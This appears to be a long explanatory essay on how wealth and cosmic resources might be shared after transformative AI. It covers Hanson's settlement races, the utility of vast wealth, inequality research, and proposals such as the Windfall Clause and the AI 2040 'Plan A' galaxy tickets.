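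Some people may want to fill a galaxy with life. In an estimate he meant to be very conservative, the philosopher Nick Bostrom assumed that each star system could support a billion lives per century. At that rate, one person's 125 billion stars could support more than 10²⁰ lives every century. But Newberry cautions in *How many lives does the future hold* that such estimates are of how many people could exist, which may be far more than anyone should expect. If hardly anyone wants populations that large, most galaxies might go unused.

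### What a scramble would waste

Even a plentiful resource can run short if people destroy much of it in the rush to claim it. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson modelled space settlement when nobody enforces property rights and each unsettled star system goes to whoever arrives first. He was trying to explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens. In his model, settlers land at a star, build up their industry and launch small craft, called seeds, towards other stars. Those who stay to enjoy what they have found fall behind those who quickly turn it into more seeds. After many generations, the frontier belongs to descendants of the fastest settlers, whatever the original settlers wanted.

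Once the frontier reaches a steady speed, an average of one seed from each system survives to settle another. If two survived, some settlers could leave sooner or fly further and still have one seed survive, and they would pull ahead until the surplus was gone. A system that launched a million seeds would therefore lose all but one of them on average.

Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. The settlers take what supports rapid growth and move on, so latecomers might still find plenty of starlight and raw material. His model also depends on colonies acting independently, with aims that vary or change, long enough for the fastest to dominate. He acknowledged that it left out property rights and other kinds of coordination between colonies. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) argues that the outcome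 depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

There might not be enough generations for this kind of selection. *Space races* (Sandberg 2018) points out that probes sent directly to distant galaxies would make only a few stops. But a race would still use a lot of fuel. Even with perfect conversion of mass into energy, launching probes at 80% of the speed of light would burn 40% of the mass set aside for the launch, and launching them at 99% would burn 86%. If two equally rich groups both sped up from 80% to 99%, neither would gain on the other, and each would send less than a quarter as much mass as it would have at 80%. But both would arrive sooner and be able to reach more galaxies.

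A group that burned the entire solar system on one launch to claim a billion galaxies would lose very little compared with what it gained. The waste becomes serious if settlers do the same at every stop, and they might, because Sandberg finds that seizing nearby resources first is an effective way to travel far at high speed.

A race could also produce an extremely unequal division. If each group can see what the other is doing, the richer one can send a slightly faster probe to every target and take everything, even if it started with only 51% of the resources. Sandberg notes that the poorer group might do better by launching in secret or concentrating on a few targets. Collisions with dust may also limit everyone to a similar top speed. Still, the poorer group would have much more to gain than the richer one from agreeing on a division in advance, so agreement should be easier before anyone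 knows which group will be ahead.

### Are the limits wrong, or too far away to matter?

These calculations assume that the density of dark energy stays constant as space expands, which means that *w*, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, is −1. As of 2021, the best estimates of *w* were within about 10% of that value. *The Shared Causal Pasts and Futures of Cosmological Events* (2013) notes that a different value of *w* could change its conclusions about which distant events can ever affect one another.

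If *w* is between −1 and −1/3, expansion still accelerates and the number of reachable galaxies is still finite. If *w* is above −1/3, travellers could eventually reach any number of galaxies, but Ord doubts that this would give them unlimited resources. Most matter would probably have decayed by the time they arrived, and they would eventually meet other civilisations with claims of their own. If *w* is below −1, expansion would one day tear apart galaxies and even atoms, leaving less time to use resources. None of these cases allows faster-than-light travel, so the supply at any given date would still be limited.

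Expansion may also prove infeasible. An intergalactic spacecraft would have to survive for millions of years, slow down at its destination and build a settlement from local materials. Ord thinks the journey would be particularly difficult for flesh-and-blood humans. If nobody can make it, claims to other galaxies are worthless, but resources on Earth and around the Sun become scarcer relative to what people might want. An equal share of the Sun's output is 10²⁰ times smaller than an equal share of the output of the reachable universe.

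The most distant limits on resources are too remote to matter for the division. In *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman conclude that eternal material life is implausible in any universe, but they concede that such limits may be of more philosophical than practical interest. The limits on sunlight could matter much sooner, depending on how fast energy use grows. At 0.1% a year, humanity would need all of the Sun's output in about 31,000 years, though it would never need that much if people stopped wanting more.

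Many people might be satisfied with a tiny fraction of an equal share, though a larger share might still benefit them. But a large total supply of resources does not guarantee anyone even that fraction. If one owner can claim the Sun's entire output and wants to use all of it for computation, everyone else will have only what that owner allows them.

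## If everyone is rich, why does it matter who has more?

Alexander uses his joke about the moon to argue seriously that people who are already comfortable have little to fear. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has pledged to give 10% of his wealth to people less fortunate than himself. Alexander wrote in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* that if people like Amodei end up owning galaxies, the worst outcome for his readers is owning a terraformed moon in one of them. He thought readers were wasting a unique chance to influence history for a moon 20% bigger than everyone else's.

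Alexander restated the argument with figures in *Open Thread 415*. If the economy grows a hundredfold, $25,000 in the stock market today becomes $2.5 million. People who saved nothing could keep today's standard of living if charity and government together passed on 1% of all wealth, or 0.0001% if the economy grew a millionfold by spreading through the solar system. Americans now give about 2% of income to charity, and their government redistributes about 25%. The comparison is loose because these are shares of income, not wealth, but the required amounts are clearly small. He concluded that going from a six-figure to an eight-figure fortune before the transition would gain someone little except pride.

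He made two exceptions. He thought some savings were worth having, because people who lose their jobs early might have a very bad time before they benefit from growth. He also took the danger of rule by a few oligarchs seriously, but more as a threat to democracy and freedom than as a reason for his readers to fear poverty.

### How much better is a thousand times more?

A family living in one room gains a lot from a second room. It gains less from a fifth, and a twentieth might stay empty. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility, where utility measures how good an outcome is for someone. Alexander's argument depends on how quickly the gains diminish.

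Suppose one person ends up with 10²⁰ times the resources of a typical person today, and another with 10²³ times. If utility is logarithmic, every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount. Counting that amount as one and the utility of today's typical resources as zero, the two people have utilities of 20 and 23, so the second is 15% better off. If utility is linear, the second is 1,000 times better off. If utility is bounded, no amount of resources can raise it above a certain ceiling. For example, a person might get halfway to the ceiling with 1,000 times today's resources and three-quarters of the way with 3,000 times. Both people would then be so close to the ceiling that the difference between them would be imperceptible.

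The 15% depends on where the scale starts, so it is safer to ask what risks someone would take. Suppose the first person can swap 10²⁰ for a gamble that pays 10²³ if it succeeds and leaves them with only today's typical resources if it fails. The table shows how likely success must be for the swap to be worthwhile.

| How utility grows | Utility of 10²⁰ | Utility of 10²³ | Chance of success needed |
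|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 20 | 23 | 87% |
| Linear | 10²⁰ | 10²³ | 0.1% |
| Bounded, as in the example | almost 1 | almost 1 | all but certain |

A moon the size of ours, as far from a star like the Sun as we are, catches about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ watts of sunlight, roughly a thousand times what all of humanity uses now and about 10¹³ times what the average person uses. By the same method, if energy stands in for resources and utility is logarithmic, a neighbour whose moon catches 20% more sunlight is only 0.6% better off. But an equal share of the starlight in the reachable universe is about 4 × 10²⁰ times what the moon catches, and would make its owner about 2.6 times as well off as the moon's owner. So on these assumptions, Alexander is right to make fun of the slightly bigger moon, but the difference between a moon and an equal share isn't trivial.

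### Who would still want more?

Most people's desire for comfort probably levels off early. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) calculate that if the world economy grew 50 to 75 times larger, 5% of its output would pay everyone a basic income of $40,000 a year. That growth would take only about six doublings. Somebody with a good home, excellent medical care and robots to do the housework might struggle to think of much else to buy.

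Some things stay scarce however rich people become. Suppose 1,000 people want the 100 houses on a particular beach. If everyone's fortune grows a hundredfold, house prices there can grow a hundredfold too, and the same 100 people will live there. Alexander's saver with $2.5 million could buy much more of anything machines can make more of, but would be no better able to afford one of those houses.

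Unequal wealth may still matter for how long people live. A critic of *AI 2040: Plan A* argued in July 2026 that people who owned different numbers of galaxies under the plan would differ in lifespan as well as in the size of their houses. A mind needs usable energy to keep thinking, and a thousand galaxies contain about a thousand times as much of it as one. The owner of one galaxy would therefore live about a thousandth as long as the owner of a thousand, because of how people happened to divide wealth in the decade when AGI arrived.

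The shorter life would still be very long. If people could get energy by dropping matter into black holes, as Ord describes, a galaxy of 100 billion Suns could supply one person at today's rate of energy use for about 2 × 10⁴⁶ years, provided the matter did not decay first. A life a thousand times as long may not be a thousand times as good. Someone who valued every extra year equally would give up a guaranteed billion years for a 51% chance of two billion and a 49% chance of dying today. Many people would refuse, which suggests they care less about additional years once they have a great many. But a person whose energy was running out might want another year as badly as anyone does now, and would know a neighbour had plenty of energy to spare.

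The critic also pointed out that poverty still kills people in rich countries, through homelessness, rationed medicine and untreated illness, even though those countries are far richer than any country was 500 years ago. This is good evidence that general wealth does not keep everyone alive, but weaker evidence that someone who owned a galaxy would lack anything important.

Moral aims can also call for more resources, though a limited amount is enough to satisfy some of them. Bostrom and colleagues call such values "resource-satiable". They imagine a government that cares mostly about giving people meat and only a little about animals. While the country is poor, the government might allow factory farming because it makes meat cheaper. Once the country is extremely rich, even a slight concern for animals would be enough to end the practice. Abundance can settle disagreements like this when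 cost is the only obstacle, but not when somebody objects to the aim itself.

Other aims have no natural stopping point. A person who wants as many happy lives as possible, for example, can always use another galaxy. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) describes a "common-sense utopia" in which 100 billion wonderfully happy people live in peace and freedom, and Earth is a natural paradise. Most people would probably be delighted with it. But if value grows in proportion to the resources put to good use, even an ideal society filling the Milky Way would achieve only about one part in 20 billion of what is possible.

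Digital minds make such aims even harder to satisfy. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* argues that they could benefit far more than humans from each unit of resources, partly because so many of them could exist. The argument builds on Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary creature that enjoys whatever it consumes so much that a utilitarian would have to sacrifice everyone else to it. A utilitarian who owned a galaxy might want to fill it with such minds, and then want another galaxy to make room for more of them.

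Linear value implies that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Few people would accept this, and Moorhouse and MacAskill take it as one reason to consider views on which value has a ceiling. But if the ceiling applies to the whole universe, which may contain a vast number of alien civilisations, humanity can change the total only slightly, and value is still almost linear over such a small range. Similarly, a billionaire gets practically twice as much benefit from $2 as from $1, even though money has diminishing returns for her.

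People with moral aims could be satisfied with much less if they believed there was a limit to how much good humanity itself can contribute. But Moorhouse and MacAskill think the most natural version of this view counts good and bad things separately, so even a tiny proportion of resources put to bad uses could spoil an otherwise excellent future. However many galaxies someone with that view owned, they would still care what other owners did with theirs.

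People with modest wishes may also need resources to protect themselves, and how much they need depends on what their neighbours have. In a simple model of conflict, each side's chance of winning equals its share of their combined resources. A person with 10²⁰ times today's typical resources has an even chance against an equal, but only about one chance in a thousand against a neighbour with a thousand times as much as they have. Making both of them a million times richer would not change the odds.

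Defenders might do better than the model suggests. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten thought that an advanced civilisation could survive an attack by an object travelling at nearly the speed of light, because the object would give off signals as it hit interstellar dust. The signals would reach the defenders first, so they could deflect the object with lasers. But the commenter also thought that hiding would be a mistake if it made a civilisation grow more slowly than its enemies. This gives even an owner with no grand plans a reason to keep up, unless laws or distance make an attack unlikely.

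### Would people mind having the smaller moon?

In his Stratechery article, Thompson asks whether it matters who owns the robots if the robots satisfy every material desire. He thinks people would probably still care, because their happiness depends on how they compare with others. He first flew when he was about ten, which gave him some status in his small Wisconsin town because many of his friends had never flown. Technology has made people richer, but it has also given them far more people to envy, since anyone with a phone can now see strangers on private jets.

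Some of the best evidence that comparisons affect happiness comes from Norway, where tax records became easy to look up online in 2001. *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being* (Perez-Truglia, 2020), which uses surveys from 1985 to 2013, finds that the happiness gap between richer and poorer people then grew by 29%, and the gap in life satisfaction by 21%. Publishing the records did not in itself change anyone's income, so the gaps probably grew because people learned where they stood, or because others began to treat them differently. This does not show that Norwegians became less happy on average, because the rich may have gained as much as the poor lost.

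Research on unequal places suggests the opposite. In *The effects of U.S. county and state income inequality on self-reported happiness*, Sommet and Elliot (2022) matched the Gini coefficients of American counties with answers to a national survey that asks people how happy and healthy they are. One dataset covered more than 13,000 people, and three others each followed more than 3,000 people over time. They concluded that the effects of inequality were equivalent to zero. This is a stronger result than failing to find an effect, because it requires showing that any effect is too small to matter.

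*Inequality and Social Rank* reports that recent studies of whole countries, using larger datasets, suggest that inequality has no discernible effect on wellbeing in relatively advanced economies and may go with higher wellbeing in poorer ones. Some earlier studies had found that inequality went with higher wellbeing, others with lower wellbeing and others with neither. *Income inequality and subjective well-being* (Ngamaba, Panagioti and Armitage, 2017) set out to explain why these results differed.

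There is more evidence that inequality is linked to mental illness. *The association between income inequality and adult mental health at the subnational level* describes an earlier meta-analysis in which the risk of depression was 19% higher in more unequal populations. If 100 people in every 1,000 had depression in a more equal place, about 119 would have it in a less equal one. Another meta-analysis, of mental health difficulties of any kind, found a much weaker link of 0.06 standard deviations. This means a person chosen at random from the more unequal group would have worse mental health than one from the more equal group only about 52% of the time. *Perspectives in poverty and mental health* cites a 2022 review of 42 studies, with 7.7 million participants, that also linked inequality to depression and psychosis. These are correlations, and unequal places may differ in other ways, such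 as how easily poor people can see a doctor.

The results from Norway and the American counties are compatible. A town of 100 people has the same 100 ranks whether the richest person has twice as much as the poorest or a thousand times as much. If happiness depended only on rank, greater inequality would therefore leave average happiness unchanged, even if everybody cared intensely about their position. *Inequality and Social Rank* also finds that extra income raises life satisfaction more in more equal countries, as one would expect if rank matters. When neighbours' incomes are $1,000 apart, a $10,000 raise moves someone past ten of them, but when they are $10,000 apart, the same raise moves that person past only one.

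It is hard to say how far these findings would apply to people rich enough to own moons. Everyone in these studies had an ordinary human lifespan and lived in an economy that ran on wages, and none had a neighbour who might live a thousand times longer. But the Norwegian result suggests that wealth alone will not stop people from comparing themselves with others, since Norway is already one of the richest countries in history.

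Distance might do more than abundance to stop people comparing themselves with others. Thompson suggests that exploring other galaxies would help, because people would no longer see how everybody else lived. If the nearest neighbour were millions of light years away, any news of their wealth would be millions of years old. People could also edit their own preferences to be content with whatever they had, though Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that this could leave them satisfied with lives far worse than they might have had.

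Alexander suggested competing for something other than wealth. Jeff Bezos, Malala Yousafzai and Dolly Parton all have high status of different kinds. St Veronica is famous for giving Jesus a cloth to wipe his face, and one in 2,500 girls in America has her name, while nobody remembers the richest olive merchant in Jerusalem that year. This might comfort people who mainly want to be admired, but it would not help someone who wanted another billion years of life.

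### What exactly is wrong with inequality?

People who object to inequality may mean that some people have too little, that some have more than others, or that some have power over others. Abundance does not address these three complaints equally well.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that what matters morally is whether each person has enough, a view called sufficiency. In one of his examples, ten people each need at least five units of food or medicine to survive, and there are only 40 units. If they split the units equally, each gets four and everyone dies, but an unequal split can save eight people. Sufficiency explains why a hungry person's poverty seems much worse than a millionaire's failure to become a billionaire. If it is right, people who have everything they need have no complaint about someone else owning a galaxy.

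It is hard to say how much is enough. A person in 1900 could live a normal life without a telephone, but someone without one today may struggle to apply for a job. If having enough means being able to take part in society, the threshold rises as other people get richer. It also seems odd that a thousandfold difference in lifespan should stop mattering once the shorter life passes some threshold.

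Growth makes this complaint much cheaper to address, but somebody still has to pay. Bostrom and colleagues point out that whether a poor state gives away 0.1% of its income or nothing makes little difference, because neither would help many people. An enormously rich state might be able to give everyone on Earth an excellent life with 0.1%, so whether it gave anything could matter much more than whether it gave 0.1% or 10%. They therefore want to ensure that those in control are at least slightly generous, which they call "epsilon-magnanimity", after the Greek letter mathematicians use for a very small quantity.

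Alexander expects this much generosity because many people who are getting rich from AI have shown an interest in giving away some of their wealth. That is encouraging, but they may not follow through. Supporting everyone would also cost more if the population grew. If the economy grew a millionfold and the population ten-thousandfold, giving everyone today's standard of living would take 1% of all wealth, instead of the 0.0001% needed if the population stayed the same.

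An egalitarian would object to the division even if everybody had enough, partly because nobody seems to deserve a thousand galaxies for having owned the right shares in a particular decade. Bostrom and colleagues argue that superintelligence could kill a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of artificial intelligence, so fairness requires that she receive a commensurate share of the benefits if it goes well. An investor could reply that he took the same risk and also paid for the research. That might justify giving him more than her, but it is hard to see how it could justify a thousand galaxies for him and a moon for her.

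Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a future in which some groups live short, natural human lives while others live extraordinarily long, enhanced ones. They suggest that if inequality is bad in itself, such a world could be a moral catastrophe, even if each group had chosen its own way of life.

A well-known reply, which the philosopher Derek Parfit called the levelling-down objection, is that equality can increase without benefiting anybody. Suppose Ann has one galaxy and Ben has a thousand. Destroying 999 of Ben's galaxies would make them equal but do nothing for Ann. An egalitarian can say that equality is one good among several and that the destruction would do more harm than good, but must still accept that it would make the world better in one respect. Parfit described an alternative view in which benefits count for more when they go to people who are worse off. On that view, giving one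 of Ben's galaxies to Ann may be a great improvement, but destroying it would not be, because nobody would benefit.

Abundance does not answer the egalitarian objection to inequality, because the absolute gap between Ann and Ben grows with the economy even if their shares stay the same. *Capital in the 22nd Century* also predicts that some fortunes will outgrow others. Someone who gives extra weight to the worse off has less to worry about, but only if Ann, the poorer of the two, is already close to the limit of how well her life can go.

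Inequality of power can be objectionable even when the powerful treat everyone well. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are free only if nobody can interfere in their lives at will, an ideal he calls non-domination. A slave with a kind master may do much as he likes, but he isn't free, because the master could change his mind tomorrow. The owner of Alexander's moon has the same problem, because the moon is in one of Amodei's galaxies. The owner might rely on Amodei for transport, defence and even sunlight. If Amodei or his heirs could withdraw any of these, the owner would have to stay on good terms with them.

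This is close to L Rudolf L's original worry about people whose labour nobody needs. A reader on Astral Codex Ten made the related point that if AI did the work and humans stayed in control, politics and law alone would decide everyone's income. Workers today can strike or change employers if they dislike their terms, but people living on an allowance from someone else's galaxy would have no work to withhold.

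Most people seem to care more about controlling their own lives than about controlling other people's. Bostrom and colleagues expect that most people would prefer guaranteed power over their own life to a 10% chance of power over ten lives and a 90% chance of no power. If so, power has diminishing returns just as money does, and concentrating it in a few hands wastes most of its value. Bostrom and colleagues infer that everyone should keep a decent degree of control over their own life, perhaps through rights that nobody can take away or sell. That would still allow some people to be much more powerful than others.

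One objection is that great wealth need not bring power over anyone. In a well-run democracy, a billionaire has one vote and cannot evict a neighbour who owns her house. But billionaires can also pay for lobbyists and election campaigns, and a person with a thousand galaxies could afford far more, including an army. Another objection is that any government strong enough to restrain that person could dominate everybody else. Pettit's general answer is that citizens must be able to contest and control what their government does. That would be harder if the government no longer needed their taxes or their service as soldiers.

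Making everyone richer does not by itself reduce this kind of dependence. A recipient would be safer with a small moon that nobody could take back than with a much larger one that Amodei's heirs could reclaim at any time.

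## What ways of dividing resources have been proposed?

The more modest proposals divide company profits on Earth, and the most ambitious one divides other galaxies. A plan to give people property that nobody can take back, such as a moon, must specify who qualifies, what they receive, whether they may sell it, and who will stop a stronger neighbour from seizing it.

### Sharing the profits of AI companies

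The Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, is a promise by an AI company to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous. The company signs a binding contract long before it knows whether it will earn that much, so signing costs it little. The amount it owes depends on its profits as a share of world output. Suppose world output is $100 trillion, and a company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of that, 1% on the part between 0.1% and 1%, and 20% on the part between 1% and 10%. If it earned $5 trillion, it would owe $809 billion, or about $100 for everyone alive.

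A company could pay less by keeping its reported profits low, for instance by spending its surplus on more data centres. It could also try to change the terms once large profits looked likely. OpenAI originally capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would have gone to its nonprofit parent. When it reorganised in October 2025, it replaced the capped returns with ordinary shares and gave the nonprofit about a quarter of the company. The nonprofit may end up better off under the new terms, but the public it was meant to benefit had no vote on them.

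Bostrom's 2025 Open Global Investment model would divide the gains through ordinary shares. Private companies would build AGI under their own government's supervision, and people, funds and governments worldwide could buy stakes in them. Bostrom compares this with a national programme like the Manhattan Project and an international laboratory like CERN. One attraction is that courts and stock exchanges already deal with shares. Foreign governments that owned part of the leading company would also have less reason to sabotage it. But people would benefit in proportion to what they could afford to invest, so the model comes close to putting the shareholding claim into practice, with more shareholders. The host government could also change the law later and take foreign investors' stakes.

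A public wealth fund holds shares on behalf of people who could not afford many themselves. OpenAI proposed one for the United States in April 2026, to give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. Governments can also give people investments directly. American law provides $1,000 in an investment account for each citizen born between 2025 and 2028. The child generally can't withdraw the money before turning 18.

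The more a fund pays out now, the smaller its share of total wealth will be later. In the earlier example of an economy run entirely by machines, capital earns 25% a year after wear, and the economy grows at 19%. A fund that paid out 6% of its value each year would grow as fast as the economy. If it paid out the full 25%, it would stay the same size while the economy grew, and its share of total wealth would halve every four years. A national fund would also leave out most of the world's people. The worldwide capital tax that Trammell and Patel favour could pay for a fund that covered everyone, but no existing body has the power to collect it.

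### A dividend tied to computing power

The AI Futures Project's July 2026 scenario, *AI 2040*, contains the most detailed scheme. Daniel Kokotajlo and his team of forecasters call it Plan A and describe it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, report that the team gives Plan A or something like it a 5–20% chance of happening. Even if it happened, Kokotajlo would put the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%.

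In the scenario, the United States and China inspect each other's data centres and agree to hold AI at the level of top human experts from the mid-2030s, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans have jobs. Governments limit how fast companies can add computing power and robots. Companies have to buy permits to add more, and the proceeds fund a "citizen's dividend".

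According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the dividend starts at $25,000 per person per year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. It rises with the production of computing power, which gives people a claim on what is growing. A fixed sum in dollars might buy a comfortable life as the price of nearly everything else collapses, but still be a shrinking share of the economy.

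Bayesian Investor's *Plan A, by AI-2040* (2026), a review that broadly endorses the plan, gives a different starting dividend of $45,000 in 2032. It also quotes a limit of 80 million robots for the United States that year, with permits costing about $200,000 each. At that price, selling all the permits would raise $16 trillion, or about $47,000 for each of 340 million Americans, which would be enough to cover the dividend. The reviewer thinks the permit price is too low, given the plan's other assumptions.

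The reviewer also expects the robot limits to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. The United States would object to limits based on how many robots each country already had, while limits based on population would reduce China's lead. Other countries would have less bargaining power than either. In Alexander's summary, they get access to the AIs and a share of future wealth in return for following the rules, but he says this "isn't strictly necessary" and calls it "a nice gesture". A Nigerian family might receive a great deal under Plan A, but mainly because the two strongest countries chose to give it.

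One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement asked whether the American government could simply decide not to pay the dividend. There is a small precedent in Alaska, which has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of that year's money, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto. Plan A has some protection against a coup, because from about 2040 aligned AIs have the final say over things like nuclear weapons. But humans still make ordinary policy, so a legislature could lawfully cut the dividend when hardly any voters would have jobs to fall back on.

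### Tickets to other galaxies

Plan A includes a scheme for governing space once superintelligence exists, with auctions for galaxies. Alexander says the team took this part out of the main text because they worried that the auctions would put policymakers off. It is in an epilogue and a supplement on space governance. Alexander, Forethought, the July critic and several readers have described those documents, and their descriptions outline the scheme but don't give the auction rules.

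Under one proposal, everyone would get tickets worth, on average, a ten-billionth of the reachable universe. They could sell the tickets, perhaps after a waiting period. A tenth of the resources would go to people who had behaved altruistically. Another option, discussed in the supplement, is to release resources in stages, with 10% now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium and so on.

Under Plan A, people would start with the same tickets regardless of their wealth. This would be far more equal than the method in *If the stars were given out today*, which imagines dividing the stars in proportion to current wealth. If average wealth is about $60,000, that method would give someone with average wealth two and a half galaxies, someone with $60 a four-hundredth of a galaxy, and someone with $60 billion two and a half million galaxies.

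People with the same tickets could end up with different holdings. Sharing 20 billion galaxies equally among ten billion people would give them two each, but if the organisers raffled off each galaxy separately, about 14% of people would win nothing and about 5% would win five or more. The organisers could instead give everyone an equal piece of every galaxy. If each galaxy had 100 billion stars, everyone would own ten stars in each of 20 billion galaxies. That would be fair but very inconvenient, and people would want to trade under either method.

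The reward for altruism would be hard to run well. If a million people qualified, they would share 2 billion galaxies, or 2,000 each, while an equal split of the rest would give everybody 1.8. With a prize more than a thousand times the ordinary share, many people would learn to look altruistic. The critic makes this complaint and considers the reward one of the least likely parts of the scheme. Plan A predicts reliable lie detectors by 2037, which might expose people who had acted only for the prize. Another safeguard would be to count only good deeds done before anyone had heard of the reward, though that would give nobody a reason to behave better.

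### Should people be able to sell their share?

*Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* objects most strongly to letting people resell their tickets. If rich people can buy tickets with their assets on Earth, the wealth they had before AGI turns into permanent control of galaxies, however equally everyone started. The paper therefore proposes banning all transfers, including thousand-year leases and loans secured on a person's share. American law already bans some transfers, such as selling a kidney or signing away Social Security benefits.

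The critic presents this as a way to avoid a permanent underclass without massive redistribution, which the critic thinks will stay politically unacceptable. A commenter is less pessimistic, partly because people who can no longer hope to get rich might stop opposing redistribution.

The critic compares Plan A's tickets to the vouchers used in Russia's privatisation. Starting in October 1992, the government gave citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies or sell for cash. Many sold cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled much of Russian industry. This is a useful warning, but many Russians sold during very high inflation, when they badly needed money, whereas someone with a dividend of $1.6 million a year could wait for a good offer.

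Ownership also became concentrated in ways other than resale. The rules let managers and workers acquire controlling stakes in their own firms on favourable terms. From 1995 the government handed stakes in several of the largest oil and metals companies to a small group of bankers, through auctions that the bankers helped to run. A ban on selling vouchers would not have prevented this. Since Plan A also uses auctions, who may bid and who checks the bidding matter at least as much as a ban on resale.

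A commenter on the announcement doubted that the rich could afford to buy most people's tickets, and a rough calculation supports this. According to one of the scenario's footnotes, as another reader quotes it, the average person's real wealth rises about 200-fold during the 2030s, which would take it from $60,000 to $12 million. If the richest 1% owned half of everything and spent all of it on tickets, they could offer everyone else about $6 million each. That is less than four years of the dividend at its 2035 level, and anyone who cared about having a galaxy would probably refuse.

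But some people don't care about galaxies. If only 30% of people were willing to sell, the same buyers could offer each of them about $20 million. The buyers would then own 31% of space, and each would have 31 times an equal share. Resale could therefore create great inequality even if most people kept their tickets.

Banning sales also has a drawback, because it blocks trades that would help both sides. Suppose Maria wins a galaxy ten billion light years away but wants to live near Earth, while Tom has a nearby star but would rather have room for billions of descendants. Both would gain from a swap, but the ban would forbid it. The critic accepts this drawback, pointing out that the law doesn't let people sell themselves into slavery either, even willingly.

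The critic also suspects that nearly everyone would find some use for their share, even if they only mined it and sent the output to Earth. But most galaxies, including Maria's, are too far away for anything sent from them to reach Earth.

I think a better rule would let people exchange one piece of space for another, but not for money or property on Earth. Maria and Tom could then make their swap, but a billionaire could not use a fortune from before AGI to buy out either of them. Some people would arrange secret payments. Courts could discourage this by refusing to enforce such deals, since few buyers would hand over a fortune for a promise the seller was free to break.

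### Later rounds and extra copies

The critic also suggests leaving most of space unallocated at first. People would divide everything within 1,000 light years of Earth now, even if existing wealth influenced the result. A later competition or civic process would assign the next 1,000 light years, and so on outwards. If one round went badly, people could change the rules before the next.

The first round would cover very little. There are on the order of ten million stars within 1,000 light years, so hundreds of people would share each one. The second shell has seven times the volume of the first, and the third 19 times, so whoever controlled the later rounds would control almost everything. The people who did best in the first round could use their winnings to make themselves more intelligent, or to influence the rules, and so do better in the second. The critic recognises the first of these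 dangers and suggests an adjustment to keep later rounds fair, but does not say how it would work.

Later rounds of distribution also give people a reason to multiply. A single distribution to everyone alive on a certain date can't reward anyone for making copies of themselves afterwards. If there is another distribution a century later, someone who has made 999 copies by then could claim a thousand shares. A commenter on the critique raised this problem. The critic replied that the rules could treat all the copies as one person, and that forcing children to share their parents' aims might violate the universal rights in Plan A's epilogue.

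If a thousand copies of a person count as one, each receives a thousandth of a neighbour's share. That seems fair when the copies are new, but less so after a century apart, when they might have different friends, jobs and beliefs. The rule also doesn't limit what large families receive. If a couple has ten children and each descendant also has ten, the fourth generation has 10,000 people, against 16 if everyone has two. None of them need be copies or have been forced to believe anything. Requiring parents to provide for children out of their own share would remove the incentive to gain resources by having more children, but children in large families would be poorer because of a choice they did not make.

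### What does the law say about owning space?

Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, outer space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies, is "not subject to national appropriation". Common Wealth's *Star Wars*, an essay from a think tank that wants the left to defend space as a commons, describes disputes over whether these words forbid private owners as well as governments from claiming territory, and whether someone can own material after removing it from where it was found. The essay says that until recently the usual interpretation ruled out both kinds of ownership, partly because private property depends on a state to guarantee it.

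Since 2015, US law has let Americans own what they mine from an asteroid, though the United States claims no sovereignty over the asteroid itself. Similarly, a fishing crew can own what it catches on the high seas without owning the sea. This distinction makes sense for a few tonnes of rock, but a company that took apart an entire asteroid would own all of its material, and an advanced civilisation could do the same to a planet.

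The 1979 Moon Agreement went further and declared the Moon and its resources the common heritage of mankind. Few countries have ratified it, and the United States, Russia and China have not. Countries can also leave the Outer Space Treaty with a year's notice. So Plan A's tickets would probably need a new treaty, and for now other countries would not have to recognise anyone's title to a galaxy.

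### What would an owner actually control?

A homeowner has several separate rights, such as the right to live in the house, keep strangers out, rent it, sell it or knock it down. The law limits most of these rights, and none of them allows the owner to imprison people there. Owning a galaxy could similarly mean having only some rights over it.

Plan A would forbid slavery and torture everywhere. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thought this was far from enough, because religious fundamentalists and other fanatics could waste large parts of the universe without breaking either rule. Another replied that the obvious alternative is an all-out struggle over whose values prevail, and that agreeing to tolerate one another has worked better than most other deals people have tried. The second reader also suggested giving residents a right to leave. Residents would need a ship and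 somewhere that would take them in for that right to be worth much.

The bans are hard to define. For example, if an owner runs a computer game whose characters scream, someone has to determine whether anything in the game is suffering. A third reader noted that the supplement acknowledges this difficulty for torture and slavery, and expresses hope that superintelligence could help.

Enforcement is even harder, because if one settler conquers an occupied galaxy, its neighbours may not find out for millions of years, and they might then strengthen their own defences rather than send an army. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops a solution that the supplement mentions only in passing. Every probe leaving the solar system would have to carry a superintelligent AI that enforces a few universal rules wherever the probe lands. The name comes from Nozick's "nightwatchman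 state", a government that only protects people and property and enforces contracts.

Such a guard would keep enough power to defeat anyone in its colony. It would watch large industrial projects and new superintelligences in case they threatened that advantage, and audit how people used computers and other resources. It would let a probe leave only if the probe carried a copy of the guard and followed rules against wasteful racing. It might also collect taxes for things that benefit everyone, such as research or defence against aliens.

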